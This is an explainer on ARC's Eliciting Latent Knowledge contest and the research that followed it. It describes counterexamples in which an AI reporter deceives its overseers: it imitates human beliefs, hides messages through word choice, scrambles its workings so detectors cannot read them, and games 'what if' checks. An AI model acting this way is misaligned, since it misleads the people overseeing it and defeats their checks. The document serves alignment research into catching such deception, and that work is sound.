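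The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals over the whole contest, most of them after the first round. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for the best kind of entry. Honorable mentions were not among the announced tiers, and ARC gave them to good ideas that it could break without assuming anything new.

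### Where the line fell

Some entrants noticed that a human simulator's answers vary less than a direct translator's, because the simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a faked image. So the builder could reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

The breaker replies with a human simulator that guesses. It works out which situations a person would think possible after watching the video, uses the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one, and answers as if that one were real. The answers now vary, but they are unrelated to what happened to the diamond. ARC's list already included the possibility that human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, and adding a random seed hardly changes that. The best entries of this kind got an honorable mention.

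A more popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI perform some task. In the most common version, the second AI had to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers inside its network. Other entrants had it predict future video, or attack or defend the sensors. Random guesses should be much less helpful here, especially if the second AI has too little computation to work backwards from a guess to the state that produced it.

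The simple version fails because the reporter can hide messages in its answers, which is called steganography. It answers as a human would but passes information to the second AI through its choice of words. With two ways to phrase each answer, a thousand answers can carry a thousand bits. When people can't answer a question, the reporter can also pass information by choosing whichever answer suits its code. The Alignment Research Center thought such channels were essentially always available, so entries vulnerable to steganography got an honorable mention at most.

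Other entrants blocked these channels by stripping out the wording or allowing only a few possible answers, and by requiring the answers to be consistent so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. The reporter then has to hide its message in a consistent story about the world. It can use details that don't affect anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can leave out obviously irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, the video also doesn't settle many relevant details, including whether anyone tampered at all.

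ARC did not know whether a reporter could do this efficiently in general. To break these entries, it had to assume that a reporter can in some cases, which it considered a substantial new assumption, so it awarded them prizes. ARC listed 16 people or teams in this family, more than in all the other winning families combined.

Other entrants proposed detecting the human simulator by looking for the model of human thinking it must contain. For example, one could train another model to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter if this works. The breaker's counterexample is a human simulator so scrambled that nobody can extract anything from it except its answers. The extreme form of this scrambling is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of hiding how a program works, though ARC thought simpler scrambling would be enough. These entries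 also got honorable mentions.

A reader objected that the cryptographic version takes an absurd amount of computation. By one estimate, obfuscating a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers would take 10²⁷ years. ARC replied that obfuscation only multiplies the computation by a constant factor for a given level of security, while the breaker can make the gap between the human simulator and the direct translator as large as they like. The reader accepted this as a counterexample under the contest's rules but still expected that, in practice, one network could learn to interpret another.

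### Marks's continuity proposal

Marks, who won the $20,000 prize, proposed that the reporter's answers should change gradually when the world does. Suppose a robber hides the theft of the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes 1 second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. The camera records the screen going up on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two frames.

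The direct translator's output is always that the diamond is gone. The human simulator's output is the same nine times, but after a tiny change in the robber's speed it becomes that the diamond is safe. The output changes because the simulator works backwards from the video to the world, and the inverse of a continuous function can be discontinuous.

To penalize such jumps, the builder has to define when the world has changed only a little. The most direct way is to compare the predictor's activations. The builder could take two scenes with similar activations and penalize the reporter during training if it gives very different answers about, say, an object's position.

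The breaker imagines a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" hardly changes the description, but it can change the meaning from a safe diamond to a stolen one. The direct translator's answer then has to change abruptly, and a human simulator can easily be the smoother of the two. The builder might train the predictor to use a more continuous representation, but nobody knows whether one always exists. Even in ordinary physics, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC had not found any definition of continuity that reliably favored the direct translator.

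### A borderline case

Several winners, including Hilton and Shakhova, limited how much of the predictor the reporter could read. The human simulator needs information about what the video shows, while the direct translator needs the predictor's intermediate results. A limit might therefore allow honest answers while making it hard to predict what people will believe.

The entries differed in who chose the activations. If the reporter chooses them separately for each question, the breaker can use almost the same counterexample that defeated an earlier strategy in the ELK report. Sometimes it takes fewer activations to predict what people will believe than to find out the truth, so the reporter saves on activations by being dishonest in exactly those cases.

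The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted that its rules were "a little bit ambiguous" about a counterexample that had the same structure as the one it had published but was not technically the same. Most of the entries also contained other ingredients that took a more complicated counterexample to defeat, so ARC rarely had to judge an entry on this question alone.

Some entrants had the builder choose a small, fixed set of activations for the reporter to read for each question. This would work if the predictor always stored a given fact in the same place. But the predictor might keep a growing list of claims in some internal language, where the position of each claim depends on the order in which the predictor added them. An honest reporter restricted to fixed positions would then be unable to answer most questions.

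Other entrants gave each of many reporters a random selection of activations, hoping that some selections would be enough for an honest reporter to translate but not for a dishonest one to simulate a human. However, if simulation needs far fewer activations, nearly every selection large enough for the honest reporter will also be large enough for the dishonest one.

### Other winning strategies

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately "P", proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version should contain enough to answer a large set of questions but too little to reconstruct the video. In the breaker's counterexample, the compressor first runs the human simulator to work out how likely a person would consider each possible set of answers, then uses the shortest code for those sets. This compresses better than an honest code because it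 discards everything that means nothing to people, but it repeats all the human simulator's mistakes. ARC was unsure whether anyone could compute such a code, since the simplest method would go through every possible world. It conceded that the strategy seems to make a bad reporter's job harder.

Abram Demski's strategy tests the reporter with "what if" questions. The builder makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that causes the reporter to give a different answer, such as "the diamond is gone". The predictor then recomputes everything that depends on the change, and a person checks whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A dishonest reporter can pass by monitoring one fixed spot in the predictor. While that spot looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If the spot is altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded "what if" question and answers as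 a human imagining that situation would. Altering the spot is also a smaller change than moving the diamond in the predictor's model, so the builder will end up making that change instead.

Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel wanted to start with a predictor so simple that honesty is the easiest way to answer. The builder would then train a series of slightly stronger predictors and reward each new reporter for differing little from the last. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a model trained to be honest early will stay honest because switching to dishonesty would take a bigger change.

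The breaker points out that a predictor may acquire a new way of thinking. In the Game of Life, for instance, it might go from tracking single cells to tracking moving objects. Even if the predictor gives the new method very little weight at first, an honest reporter needs a new translator for it. Adding a human simulator for the new method can be simpler than adding a translator, and the reporter is then honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

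ARC also discussed a strategy in which the predictor gets help from an AI that reasons with human concepts. The reporter describes the scene to this helper, and the predictor uses the helper's output. An honest description could save computation, but a human simulator gains nothing from this help because it has already done the helper's work. However, the reporter could invent a scene with a computer in the corner running a calculation that the predictor needs, and claim that everything depends on the result. The helper would then do useful work even though the description is almost entirely false.

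Many entrants tried to make the answers useful to people instead of to another AI. The Alignment Research Center thought this could favor the wrong reporter, the human simulator. That reporter uses the whole predicted video to describe a world that behaves as people expect, so a person who relies on it will predict the video well, even if the diamond is gone.

### Criticism of the judging

ARC acknowledged that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. It expected it had made plenty of mistakes but did not plan to correct them, because it lacked the time. It also warned entrants that failing to win a prize did not consistently mean their idea was bad. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but so did how similar they were, as most explored approaches it had already considered.

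One entrant disputed the verdict on a proposal that had received an honorable mention. The proposal trains a generator to produce the predictor's state *z* from a question *Q* and an answer *A*, instead of producing an answer from *z*. To answer a new question, one picks the *A* that maximizes P(*A* | *Q*) · P(*z* | *Q*, *A*), which by Bayes' rule is the most probable answer given the state. The entrant argued that the simplest generator maps "diamond" directly to the representation of a diamond, and that a complexity penalty would rule out a more complex generator that also accounts for everything people might mistake for a diamond.

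ARC first answered with a counterexample to the entrant's second submission, and only after several exchanges did it become clear that the entrant was defending the fifth. ARC then called the idea more promising than the versions that hidden messages defeat, and sketched a new counterexample in which the generator operates as if people are right until it has produced evidence of hidden tampering, and then stops doing so. ARC said that this was not yet a formal description. The case for a mistake is fairly strong here, because ARC had to look for a suitable counterexample after making the award.

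Shortly after the results, Xu wrote that nine months of work had mostly ruled out an easy trick but had not revealed any fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at about a third, and did not expect ARC to relax the problem until it found a basic reason why the problem could not be solved. A reader called it a mistake to keep the worst-case standard, arguing that training data always fit many different models, so a solution has to rely on some structure in the model, and no useful structure is present in every possible model.

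A participant who later reviewed the ELK report would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the chance of misaligned AI. The reviewer also knew many people who were confused about how ELK fitted into a larger plan, and some of them wondered what would remain to be done if ARC solved it. Christiano answered some of these questions in comments months later. The reviewer still valued the contest as an introduction to the field, and described weekend retreats and lunches in Berkeley where people compared strategies. Another participant reported spending many hours on ideas that seemed unproductive, but learned some basics of machine learning in the process.

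### After the contest

No strategy is publicly known to have met ARC's full worst-case standard. Later in 2022, ARC turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* presents as a possible route to a solution. The approach would involve finding the reason the predicted video normally shows a diamond in scenes without tampering, then checking whether that reason still applies in a new scene. ARC reported in 2025 that its theoretical work was advancing faster than at any time since 2022, but by then it was working on a broader problem. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes an effort to estimate from a model's weights how often it will fail catastrophically, and lists anomaly detection as optional. In August 2026, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work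 obsolete. ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks. In a reply under the same post, ARC called its ideas for referring to the diamond itself, as the cause of what the sensors show, "far from a complete story".

Recent experiments test whether methods recover correct answers from existing language models, on tasks where researchers can check the result. Park (2026), in *MechELK*, reports finding the model's knowledge in 78.3% of cases where its visible answer was wrong or evasive. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, anomaly detectors worked well on some tasks but not on others. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried methods that use no labels or only labels from easy tasks. They made the tests harder with misleading features, unbalanced training data and questions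 that have no factual answer, and no method did reliably well on all three. For example, most methods sorted political statements by political leaning instead of by truth. Because these experiments test particular models, even a perfect score would not meet ARC's standard, which covers every possible predictor. Canavan and colleagues did not test models that deliberately interfere with the method, and they warned that where nobody can check the answers, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe.
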